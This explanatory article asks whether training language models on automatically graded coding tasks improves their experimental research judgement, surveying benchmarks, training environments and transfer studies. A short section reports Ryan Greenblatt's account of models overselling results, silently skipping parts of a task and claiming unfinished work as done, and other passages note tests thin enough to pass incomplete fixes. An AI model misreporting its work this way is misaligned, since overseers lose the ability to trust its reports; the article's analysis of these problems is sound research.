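# Does training AI on coding benchmarks make it better at experimental research?

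## Coding benchmarks, training on tests, and the parts of an experiment

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that a computer can grade automatically. AI developers use these benchmarks to test language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also train models on very large numbers of tasks built the same way, and this coding-benchmark training has made models much better at writing and repairing software.

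Developers want the same models to do experimental research, especially in machine learning, where a researcher writes code that trains a model, runs it and reads the result. A model that writes good code can do part of that work. It is less clear whether practice at passing tests makes a model better at choosing which experiment to run or interpreting the results.

### How a coding benchmark works

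*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that many later benchmarks follow. Its data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project there has a repository, which holds its files and their history. People report bugs or request features by opening an issue, a written description of the problem. Someone who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and often adds tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check whether it behaved correctly.

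Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request only if it resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model gets the issue text and the repository from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The grader then runs the failing tests that the human fix made pass, plus a median of 51 others that check whether older features still work. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

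One task in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue describes a login function that queries the database even when it has received no username. The human fix added two lines that make the function return early. The model does not see the tests, so it has to work out the correct behaviour from the issue alone. Most fixes are larger. The average human solution in SWE-bench edits about 33 lines, which the model must find in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

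Automatic tests can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three engineers per task, and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It stopped reporting scores on that set in February 2026, after engineers audited 138 of the tasks, which its o3 model did not reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce the human fix for some tasks, which means the fix was in their training data.

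OpenAI instead recommended a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), which has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Some of the problems would take a professional hours or days. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported that the best score on the public portion had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Thin tests matter more when similar tests determine what a model is rewarded for in training.

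By late 2026, the older benchmarks left little room for improvement. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores of about 96% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though some of that presumably reflects the leaked fixes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a newer benchmark of 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for large open-source projects. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Pigott chose the tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores understate how well the models do on ordinary work. Reliability is weaker, since on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts.

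Models score even lower on messier assignments. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reported on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that places models in a simulated software company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. The same two models led again. They passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

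### From benchmark to training ground

Tasks used to grade models can also be used to train them. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first training environment of this kind, with 2,438 tasks. An environment here is a sealed copy of a project in which the model can read files, run commands and make changes, and a script that grades the outcome.

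Fourteen months later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, had 807,693 such tasks in *SWE-Universe*. Their pipeline splits a pull request into the fix and the tests. An AI agent then installs the project and writes a grading script, which has to fail on the broken code and succeed on the repaired code. A script can meet that condition without running anything, by searching the files for the text of the human fix, so a language model reads each script and rejects the ones that do this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the finished tasks still have tests that do not match the description given to the model attempting the task.

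Other developers have built similar collections. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes 10,159 environments in which the model must write an entire project from a description.

The usual way to train on such tasks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly published language model, introduced the name. The model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and the model receives a fixed reward if the answer is correct (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and nothing otherwise.

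DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a concrete example of the procedure. A language model writes by choosing one fragment of text after another, with some randomness in each choice, so its attempts at the same question differ. DeepSeek had its model answer each question 16 times. A rule checked each final answer, or test cases did for programming problems. The training software then adjusted the model to make the choices in better-scoring attempts more likely and those in worse-scoring attempts less likely. It repeated this process 10,400 times, using 32 questions each time. The version trained only this way was given no worked examples of how to reason, and its accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

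Software tasks follow the same scheme with longer attempts. The model works as an agent inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, an attempt could last 200 turns of reading, editing and running code, and was graded pass or fail at the end. They first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, because the procedure has no better attempts to favour when all attempts at a task succeed or all fail. Training one mid-sized model this way raised its score on a multi-language version of SWE-bench from about 32% to 42%.

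Tests can also steer training without reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had a strong model attempt their tasks, kept 500,000 attempts that passed the tests and a further quality filter, and trained another model to imitate them.

A pass reward depends only on whether the final output passes an automatic check. Alibaba's Qwen Team points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that test-based rewards of this kind evaluate only the final state of the repository. Two attempts that end in working code get the same reward, even if one model traced the bug to its cause and the other found a working change by luck. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to pass rewards for the same reason in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*. Whether pass rewards discourage careful work is a separate question.

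### One small experiment from start to finish

Research also involves writing code, but for a different purpose. Machine learning provides a modest example. Training a neural network means adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Most training runs vary it on a schedule, and a common one raises the rate during a short warm-up and then lowers it in a straight line towards zero. Suppose a researcher suspects that it would work better to keep the rate at its peak for most of the run and then drop it steeply at the end.

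**Question.** "Does the new schedule help?" is too vague to test. "Help" could mean a lower final error or reaching the same error sooner, and the question could cover one size of network or all of them. The researcher decides to ask whether the schedule lowers the final error of a small language model after a fixed number of steps. She has also decided, at least implicitly, that the answer is worth the computing time.

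**Hypothesis.** She needs a claim that results could contradict, preferably with a reason for it. Perhaps large steps let the network pass through a wider range of weights before it converges. If so, their advantage should grow as runs get longer, and she can test that as well as which schedule performs better.

**Design.** The old learning-rate schedule is the baseline that the new one has to beat. The controls are the network, the data, and the number of steps, which the researcher holds fixed so that only the schedule differs. An easy mistake is to try ten peak learning rates for the new schedule but run the old one at the rate already in the configuration file. The new schedule may then win only because it got more tuning.

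If she changes two things at once, say the long plateau and a steeper final drop, she will want an ablation, a run that removes one component to see how much it contributed. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports one for a loop in its pipeline that revises each environment to make it more demanding. Training on the full pipeline's output raised a model's score on a project-writing benchmark by 22.6 points, and training on environments made without the loop raised it by 17.5, so the loop seems to account for about five points of the gain.

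She also has to decide which data to measure on. A network can partly memorise its training data, so researchers set other data aside. The validation set is for making choices along the way. The makers of Tulu 3, for instance, saved copies of the model every 40 to 100 steps and kept the copy that did best on their development set, which is another name for the same thing. But the best of many copies will look better than it is, because some of its lead on that particular data is luck. Researchers therefore hold back a test set and use it only once the choices are final. (A test set is a body of data and has nothing to do with the software tests that grade a coding task.)

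**Implementation.** The new schedule takes perhaps ten lines of code, plus changes to the script that launches the runs. Bugs at this stage can be easy to miss. If the program miscounts the steps, the steep drop at the end may never happen, but the run will still finish and produce a believable number.

**Execution.** She starts the runs, restarts any that crash and watches the error curves for anything strange.

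**Analysis of noise.** Every run starts from random initial settings and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, and changing the seed changes the result a little even when nothing else has changed. The spread is the run-to-run variation. Suppose that three seeds per schedule give these final errors (the figures are invented, and lower is better):

| Schedule | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
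| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 3.21 | 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| New | 3.20 | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

The new schedule is ahead by 0.02 on average, but runs of the same schedule differ by as much as 0.05. If she had run each schedule only once, she might have gotten 3.25 against 3.19 and concluded that the new schedule was clearly better, or 3.21 against 3.24 and dropped the idea. By the usual statistical standards, she would need more than twenty runs of each schedule to detect a difference of 0.02 reliably, if the spread stayed the same. She may reasonably decide that such a small effect isn't worth that many runs.

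Published AI evaluations also have this problem. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen AI models on repairing and completing scientific software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 67.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.6%. But Fable's score comes from a single attempt per task, and Geng and colleagues warn against treating the order as established.

**Interpretation.** If the extra runs confirm the gain, it might come from the shape of the schedule, as she supposed. But the new schedule also has a higher average learning rate, and the old one might do as well with a higher peak. She would need another control to tell which explanation is right.

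In January 2026 the evaluation organisation METR had a similar puzzle with its time horizons, which are estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how the estimates moved after METR enlarged its set of tasks and replaced the software that runs the models, both in one revision. To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under the old system and 78 under the new. The confidence intervals, the ranges of values that the data leave plausible, overlap heavily, at 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150. This overlap doesn't show that the drop was noise, because the intervals also allow for a different choice of tasks, and both systems ran the same ones. When METR compared the scores task by task, o3 and one other model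 scored higher under the old system, by more than chance would easily explain. The software therefore had some effect, but METR concluded that most of the movement in its estimates came from the new tasks and from random noise.

**Report.** Finally, she writes up what she did, including failed runs and abandoned variants. A reader who sees only the successful comparison can't tell how many others she tried.

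### Which stages have an acceptance test

A benchmark task has an acceptance test, a check fixed in advance that determines whether the work is done. Parts of the schedule experiment could have one too.

| Stage | What an automatic check could settle | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and hypothesis | Almost nothing | Whether the question is worth the computing time, and what result would count against the idea |
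| Design | Whether the two configurations differ only in the schedule | Whether the baseline had a fair chance |
| Implementation | Whether the code sets the intended learning rate at every step | Very little |
| Execution | Whether every run finished and saved its results | Whether an odd curve is a bug or a discovery |
| Analysis of noise | Whether the arithmetic is right | How many seeds are enough, and which comparison to make |
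| Interpretation | Almost nothing | What caused the difference, and where else it would hold |
| Report | Whether the figures match the saved results | Whether the missing runs would change the reader's mind |

Implementation is the stage most like a SWE-bench task, because once the researcher has said exactly what the schedule should do, anyone can write a test for it before the code exists. Debugging and running the code can usefully count as implementation too, since a crashed run gives almost as clear a signal as a failed test. Experimental judgement, which means deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, covers most of the last column.

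Geng and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that coding tasks usually specify a problem, a goal and an acceptance test, while work aimed at discovery requires an agent to find worthwhile questions and test hypotheses. Their own collection shows how hard discovery tasks are to create. They set out to turn scientific software into training environments and planned seven categories of task, including discovery. Of the 2,812 tasks they had produced, 2,515 require the agent to repair broken code, 295 to write missing code, and two to make code run faster. A pipeline can produce repair and code-writing tasks in bulk because the original working code supplies the right answer.

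The division is less sharp than it looks in the table. Fixing a bug often involves guessing its cause and running a quick trial to check, which is a small experiment. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of coding agents into reasoning, exploring the repository, running existing code, writing the solution and verifying it. A researcher debugging a training script does all of these, so there is some reason to expect practice at coding tasks to help with more of an experiment than writing the code. The two kinds of work differ in their feedback. A wrong guess about a bug usually leaves a test failing, but the researcher who ran one seed of each schedule and got 3.25 against 3.19 can't tell from her code or logs that her conclusion is wrong, or at least unsupported.

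## What would count as transfer from coding to research

Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another kind. To measure it, a developer could start from one model and make two copies, train one copy with coding tasks and the other without them, and give both the same research tasks. The transfer is the difference:

transfer = research score with coding tasks − research score without coding tasks

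Transfer is negative if coding practice makes the model worse at research. The developer should repeat both runs with several seeds and compare the averages, as in the learning-rate experiment.

The measured gain also depends on whether the other copy stops training or spends the same computing time on something else. Suppose the starting model solves 20% of the research tasks, the copy trained on coding solves 26%, and a third copy trained on office chores solves 24% (the figures are invented). Coding practice then adds six percentage points over no further training, but only two over office chores. The other four may come from habits that a model can pick up on any long task, such as rereading the instructions before it stops. This is a realistic worry, since *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports gains in software engineering from training that contained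 no software tasks.

A transfer result for one model may not hold for another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematics training had opposite effects on the performance of Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on many other tasks.

### When coding was the bottleneck

A single research score lumps several skills together. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent designs a sound experiment, gets the code to work and draws the right conclusion. Give each stage a probability of success, assuming that the other stages have gone well, and the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product. These figures are invented too:

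| | Implementation | Design | Interpretation | Whole project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After coding practice | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| If design had improved instead | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Coding practice nearly doubles the agent's whole-project score, from 0.10 to 0.19, although the agent designs and interprets experiments exactly as well as before. Because the training caused the gain, it counts as transfer to the whole-project score, but not to experimental judgement. Someone who saw only the two scores couldn't distinguish this case from the one in the last row, where judgement did improve.

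One way to separate the two cases is to have a third program write the code for both copies of the model. Better coding then no longer helps, so any remaining difference must come from the other stages. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this arrangement to compare models with human experts.

Even perfect code would raise this agent's research score only to 0.20, so better coding could add almost nothing after the first round of training. If the score kept climbing well past 0.20, some other skill must have improved. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, described a similar limit in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Schulman said that a model may write far more code than a person, but this doesn't make the researcher 100 times more productive, because the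 work gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weaker or it can't check itself.

An agent that codes faster can also make more attempts, which multiplying the stages does not account for. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, two independent attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one success. On a scored research task, an automatic grader computes a fixed metric and can pick out the better attempt. On an open research question, where the researcher must also decide what evidence would answer it, the agent has to recognise the good attempt by itself, and it has not become better at interpreting results. The same improvement in coding could therefore look much larger on scored tasks than on open questions.

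### Overlap between training and test tasks

A score can also rise because the training material contained the test or something close to it. In a clear example, OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce human fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The overlap may be harder to spot in research. Some coding tasks come from machine-learning libraries, and one might involve adding a new learning-rate schedule. That schedule might also be the answer to a research benchmark that asks for a faster way to train a small network. A model that proposes it there may just be remembering that it works, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model can choose experiments.

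Training can also overlap with a benchmark more loosely, without any test item leaking. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He said that developers want good benchmark results on release day, so they take inspiration from the benchmarks, probably without meaning to, when they decide which training environments to build. The model then practices a lot on tasks that resemble the test, and its score overstates how well it would do on work that nobody had turned into a benchmark.

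Developers can at least check whether test tasks also appear in the training data. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen did this in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They compared each of their 1,700 training tasks with all six test benchmarks and found no overlap, though two of the benchmarks have the same format as the training tasks. All six consist of programming or command-line work, so the gains they measured are evidence of transfer within that kind of work.

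### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that code well usually do well at other things too. The research group Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

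Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which currently uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's relative difficulty from the models tested on several of them, and a model gets a higher index by doing better on harder benchmarks.

Several researchers have measured how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single number can capture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. That sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method, factor analysis, to 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

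The dominant factor may largely reflect model size, rather than the general intelligence a psychologist might infer from the same pattern in people's test results. Kearns (2026) argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. Larger models do better at nearly everything, and earlier factor studies had left size out of their equations. When Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

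Release date has a similar effect. As Epoch AI points out, METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that covers only about a year of releases is better evidence of whether two skills are really related, but it has fewer models to compare.

Size and date are shared causes that raise coding and research scores together without either skill helping the other. Training data can do the same. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it brings gains everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but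 coding practice would help with research only in the deep one.

Coding scores and experimental judgement could be strongly correlated even if coding practice made judgement worse. Suppose each new generation of models is larger, and the extra size adds ten points to coding and ten to judgement. Suppose each generation also gets more coding practice, which adds five points to coding but takes two from judgement. Coding then rises by 15 points a generation and judgement by 8. The two scores would correlate perfectly across generations, even though the transfer from coding practice to judgement would be negative.

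The data contain a hint that abilities are partly separate. After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a smaller one on which models score higher if they do well on agentic benchmarks and poorly on vision and difficult mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as only a bit of evidence for the contingent world, which seems right because the component is of borderline statistical significance and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

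The general factor is also weak evidence about experimental judgement because few of the benchmarks used to calculate it measure that skill. The three with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component consist of science questions, coding exercises and competition mathematics. Jaffe and Sherburn found that scores on their judgement benchmark closely follow the Epoch Capabilities Index, but this is another correlation across models. They suggest that judgement may be improving as a by-product of general capability, but they don't say which part of training is responsible.

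### Three expectations about coding practice

Researchers disagree about how far skills learned on tasks with automatic graders transfer to tasks without them. Few have forecast the effects of coding-benchmark training on its own, so the predictions below are partly inferences from their broader views.

**Coding skill carries over broadly.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to this view. He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026) that he already sees "substantial generalization" from work that a grader can verify to work that it can't. He draws an analogy with two early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did not generalise well, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, including a rough version of linear regression when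 given a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

This is an argument for training on a broad range of tasks, of which coding is only one. If breadth is what matters, a model trained only on coding might generalize as poorly as GPT-1 did. Amodei also says that his little remaining doubt about the next ten years concerns work that is hard to verify, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery.

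Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that these models are now useful in many fields. Skill learned on code may have spread to other fields, or developers may have reused a training method that worked on code with new tasks in each field. Only the first explanation is transfer in the sense used here.

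**Coding skill carries over only to implementation.** Sutskever gave Patel an analogy that suggests this. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. On this view, models score highly because they have drilled so much, so their scores are a poor guide to their other abilities.

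The analogy shows that a high score can come from drilling, but it doesn't show that the drilling hurt. The first student may still have learned something useful outside competitions. Sutskever was also talking about programming contests, which are further from research than repairing a large codebase is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct observation, in which agents completed all of the engineering on two research projects but made little headway on the research questions. We would expect this pattern if practice had improved only implementation. But the study tested finished models, so it can't establish what their training contributed. Without coding practice, the same models might have done even worse on the research questions.

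**Coding skill carries over together with bad habits.** In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that the models he works with often oversell their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. He thinks training has taught models to try to appear successful. He sees this behaviour mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, fall outside ordinary software engineering, or have results that a program can't easily check.

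Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check, rather than coding tests as such. If he is right, coding tasks with thorough tests might do little harm, and the habits would come from other parts of training. The stronger claim that matters here is that rewarding models when their code passes tests also teaches them to make work look finished, and that they then do the same in experiments.

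He gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. Those odds apply to work about as hard to check as his own was at the time. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and programs can't help.

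Applied to the two copies of one model, the three positions give different predictions for the copy that had coding practice:

| If coding skill carries over... | Working code | Choosing and interpreting experiments, with a fixed program writing the code | Skipped steps and overstated claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadly | More | Better | No increase |
| Only to implementation | More | No change | No change |
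| With bad habits | More | Could go either way | More |

The whole-project score would probably rise in every row, as it did in the bottleneck example, so a higher score on complete research projects wouldn't show which position is right. We would need to measure judgement and honesty in reporting separately. The results could also be mixed, since a model might become better at choosing experiments but also more likely to hide the ones that failed.

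### Why outsiders can rarely run the comparison

The comparison requires a version of the model trained without the coding tasks. For a leading commercial model, only the developer could make one, by repeating an expensive part of the training with those tasks removed. Outside researchers lack the training data and the intermediate versions of the model they would need to start from.

Outsiders can compare existing models, such as successive releases, or a general model and a version specialised for coding. But developers usually change many things between versions and seldom publish a full list. The mix of tasks used in reinforcement learning is especially hard to find out. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams that keep producing new environments and adding them to the mix. Even long official reports can omit notable facts about training. Kirgis and colleagues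 observe that OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller one, but the 81-page report on the models doesn't mention it.

Secrecy about training also makes overlap with test tasks hard to rule out. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results still follow the general factor. But it acknowledges that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what the model saw in training. A research task that looks new may resemble hundreds of private training environments.

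Models with downloadable weights partly solve this problem, because anyone with enough computing power can train them further and compare the result with the original. Mehta and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Its maker had already specialised it for coding, and it solved 60.1% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks before the new training began. Such an experiment therefore measures only the effect of additional practice. The earlier coding practice could have had a larger, smaller or different kind of effect, and researchers can't remove that effect from the downloaded weights.

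## Experiments that train on one kind of task and test on another

Several research groups have given downloadable models extra training on software tasks and then tested them on other tasks. Most tested them on other programming work, and a few on mathematics or web search. Other groups trained models on office tasks or research papers and tested them on software. Most of the models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, but we know what their extra training consisted of.

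### From fixing bugs to writing tests

Training a model on one kind of programming task can make it worse at another. Xie and colleagues, who made HYBRID-GYM, measured this on three kinds of task: fixing a reported issue, writing a test that exposes one, and building a library from a description. They fine-tuned the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to imitate stronger models' successful attempts at the training tasks, without using reinforcement learning.

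Three of the training sets they compared contain nothing but issue-solving. These are SWE-Gym, the early collection by Pan and colleagues, and two later ones called R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. The larger Qwen model solved these percentages of the test tasks:

| Training set | Attempts imitated | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
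| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| HYBRID-GYM | 4,470 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

Training on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym made the model several times better at fixing issues but less than half as good at writing tests. This is negative transfer between two tasks that most programmers would consider closely related. It is also a bad sign for research, because a test that exposes a bug is a small experiment. The writer has to decide what observation would distinguish broken code from working code.

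Xie and colleagues, citing a concurrent study by Zhu and colleagues, write that agents trained on issue-solving do not transfer reliably to test generation or library implementation. Their own results support the claim about test generation. However, training on each of the three issue-solving sets raised the library implementation score, though only by one to four points.

Training on SWE-smith did not cause the same harm, perhaps because its tasks come from 128 repositories, compared with 10 or 11 for the other two sets. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues found that training on 500 attempts from 500 repositories improved the model more than training on 500 attempts from seven. But the three sets also differ in size and in the models that produced the attempts, so the variety of repositories is only one possible explanation.

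To find out what the jobs have in common, Xie and colleagues sampled 200 successful attempts at each and had a language model sort the actions by purpose. Exploring the repository was the most common type of action in all three jobs, mostly with the same few search commands. They identify exploring, reasoning and writing code as the shared skills, which together made up around 70% of the actions.

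They then designed four exercises to teach them. The model has to find a function from a description of what it does, find the code responsible for an issue, list everything that a given function calls, or rewrite a function whose body is missing. In the first three exercises, it only leaves comments in the right places. The model never has to produce a finished bug fix in these exercises, yet the larger model's score on fixing issues rose by 25.4 points. The larger model also gained 7.9 points at writing tests and 5.1 at building libraries.

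The function-finding exercise looks even better when the amounts of training are nearly equal. The smaller Qwen model fixed 12.8% of issues after imitating 500 attempts at the exercise, compared with 10.6% after imitating SWE-Gym's 491 attempts at fixing issues. But SWE-Gym's attempts came from older models, and the choice of teacher model can matter a great deal. When the teacher was OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its actions in separate turns, the student learned to reason and stopped using its tools. The same attempts worked well as training data after Xie and colleagues merged those turns.

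The exercises also had to resemble the target job in ways that seem minor. In one trial, nearly all of the benefit for issue-solving disappeared when the model wrote its plan for a fix in a message instead of in a comment in the file. Short programming puzzles, which involve no repository to explore, also transferred poorly, even after Xie and colleagues placed them inside a dummy repository. If transfer between two programming tasks can depend on where the model writes its plan, we shouldn't assume that training on coding tasks helps a model choose a fair baseline for an experiment.

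### From software to mathematics and web search

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) made the best-known early claim that training on software tasks improves a model's performance on other kinds of tasks. The team, mostly at Meta, started with Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it GitHub issues with the relevant files and had it write fixes. Reinforcement learning ran for 1,600 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 issues per step.

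SWE-RL's reward came from a program that compared the text of the model's fix with the text of the human fix, without running any tests. The program scored similarity from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if the answer was in the wrong format. This meant nobody had to install the projects, but a correct fix that looked different from the human one got little credit. SWE-RL is therefore evidence about practice on software issues, but not about rewards for passing tests.

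Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a second copy of Llama on worked solutions that they had generated from the same collection of issues, mixed with general coding and conversation data. They tested all three models on tasks other than fixing issues:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing single functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using libraries, version 1 | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
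| Using libraries, version 2 | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Working out a program's input from its output | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Working out a program's output from its input | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The paper presents its results as the first demonstration that reinforcement learning on real software issues alone can improve general reasoning, and claims better results in five areas. Its table supports a weaker claim, since the library scores did not change. In mathematics, the original model often gave its answer in a form that the strict grader rejected. With a grader that accepts either form, the gain falls from 10.5 points to 2.8.

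The largest gains that don't depend on answer format are in working out what a program does. The fine-tuned copy made most of the same gains, so practice with code seems to have helped there whichever training method was used.

Wei and colleagues also write that fine-tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, made the model worse on average. That result also depends on how strictly the mathematics answers are graded. If we average the five areas, the fine-tuned copy scores 61.8 against the original's 63.2 with strict grading, but 65.4 against 64.7 with lenient grading. The experiment didn't include a copy given the same amount of reinforcement learning on something other than software, so it can't show whether software was particularly good to train on.

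Later projects also used reinforcement learning, but mostly based rewards on tests instead of text similarity. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), describes DeepSWE, an agent rewarded only for verified task completion, and Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba trained in 20,000 parallel environments. Checks for transfer did not always extend beyond software engineering. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses two variants of SWE-bench as the "other tasks" when reporting how well software training generalised.

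Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, did test outside software. They trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on 4,500 software tasks and nothing else. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. Its other scores moved much less:

| Test | Number of tasks | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 80 | 13.75% | 16.25% |
| Answering questions by searching documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 830 | 18.1% | 19.4% |
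| Completing tasks on websites (WebArena) | 812 | 15.8% | 17.0% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the model "generalizes effectively". All three scores rose, but the gain on Terminal-Bench is two tasks, and on the other two benchmarks, two equally good models would often differ by that much through luck. The trained model also averaged 4.6 turns on the search questions, up from 3.7 for the original. A tendency to keep looking may well carry over from debugging to search. It would probably help a researcher too, although a researcher also needs to know what to look for.

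The phone maker Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2-Flash model by reinforcement learning in about 120,000 software environments, with unit tests supplying the reward. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), this training also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi takes this as a sign that such training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". The scale of the training gives the result some weight, but the report describes no comparison model trained on other tasks for the same computing time.

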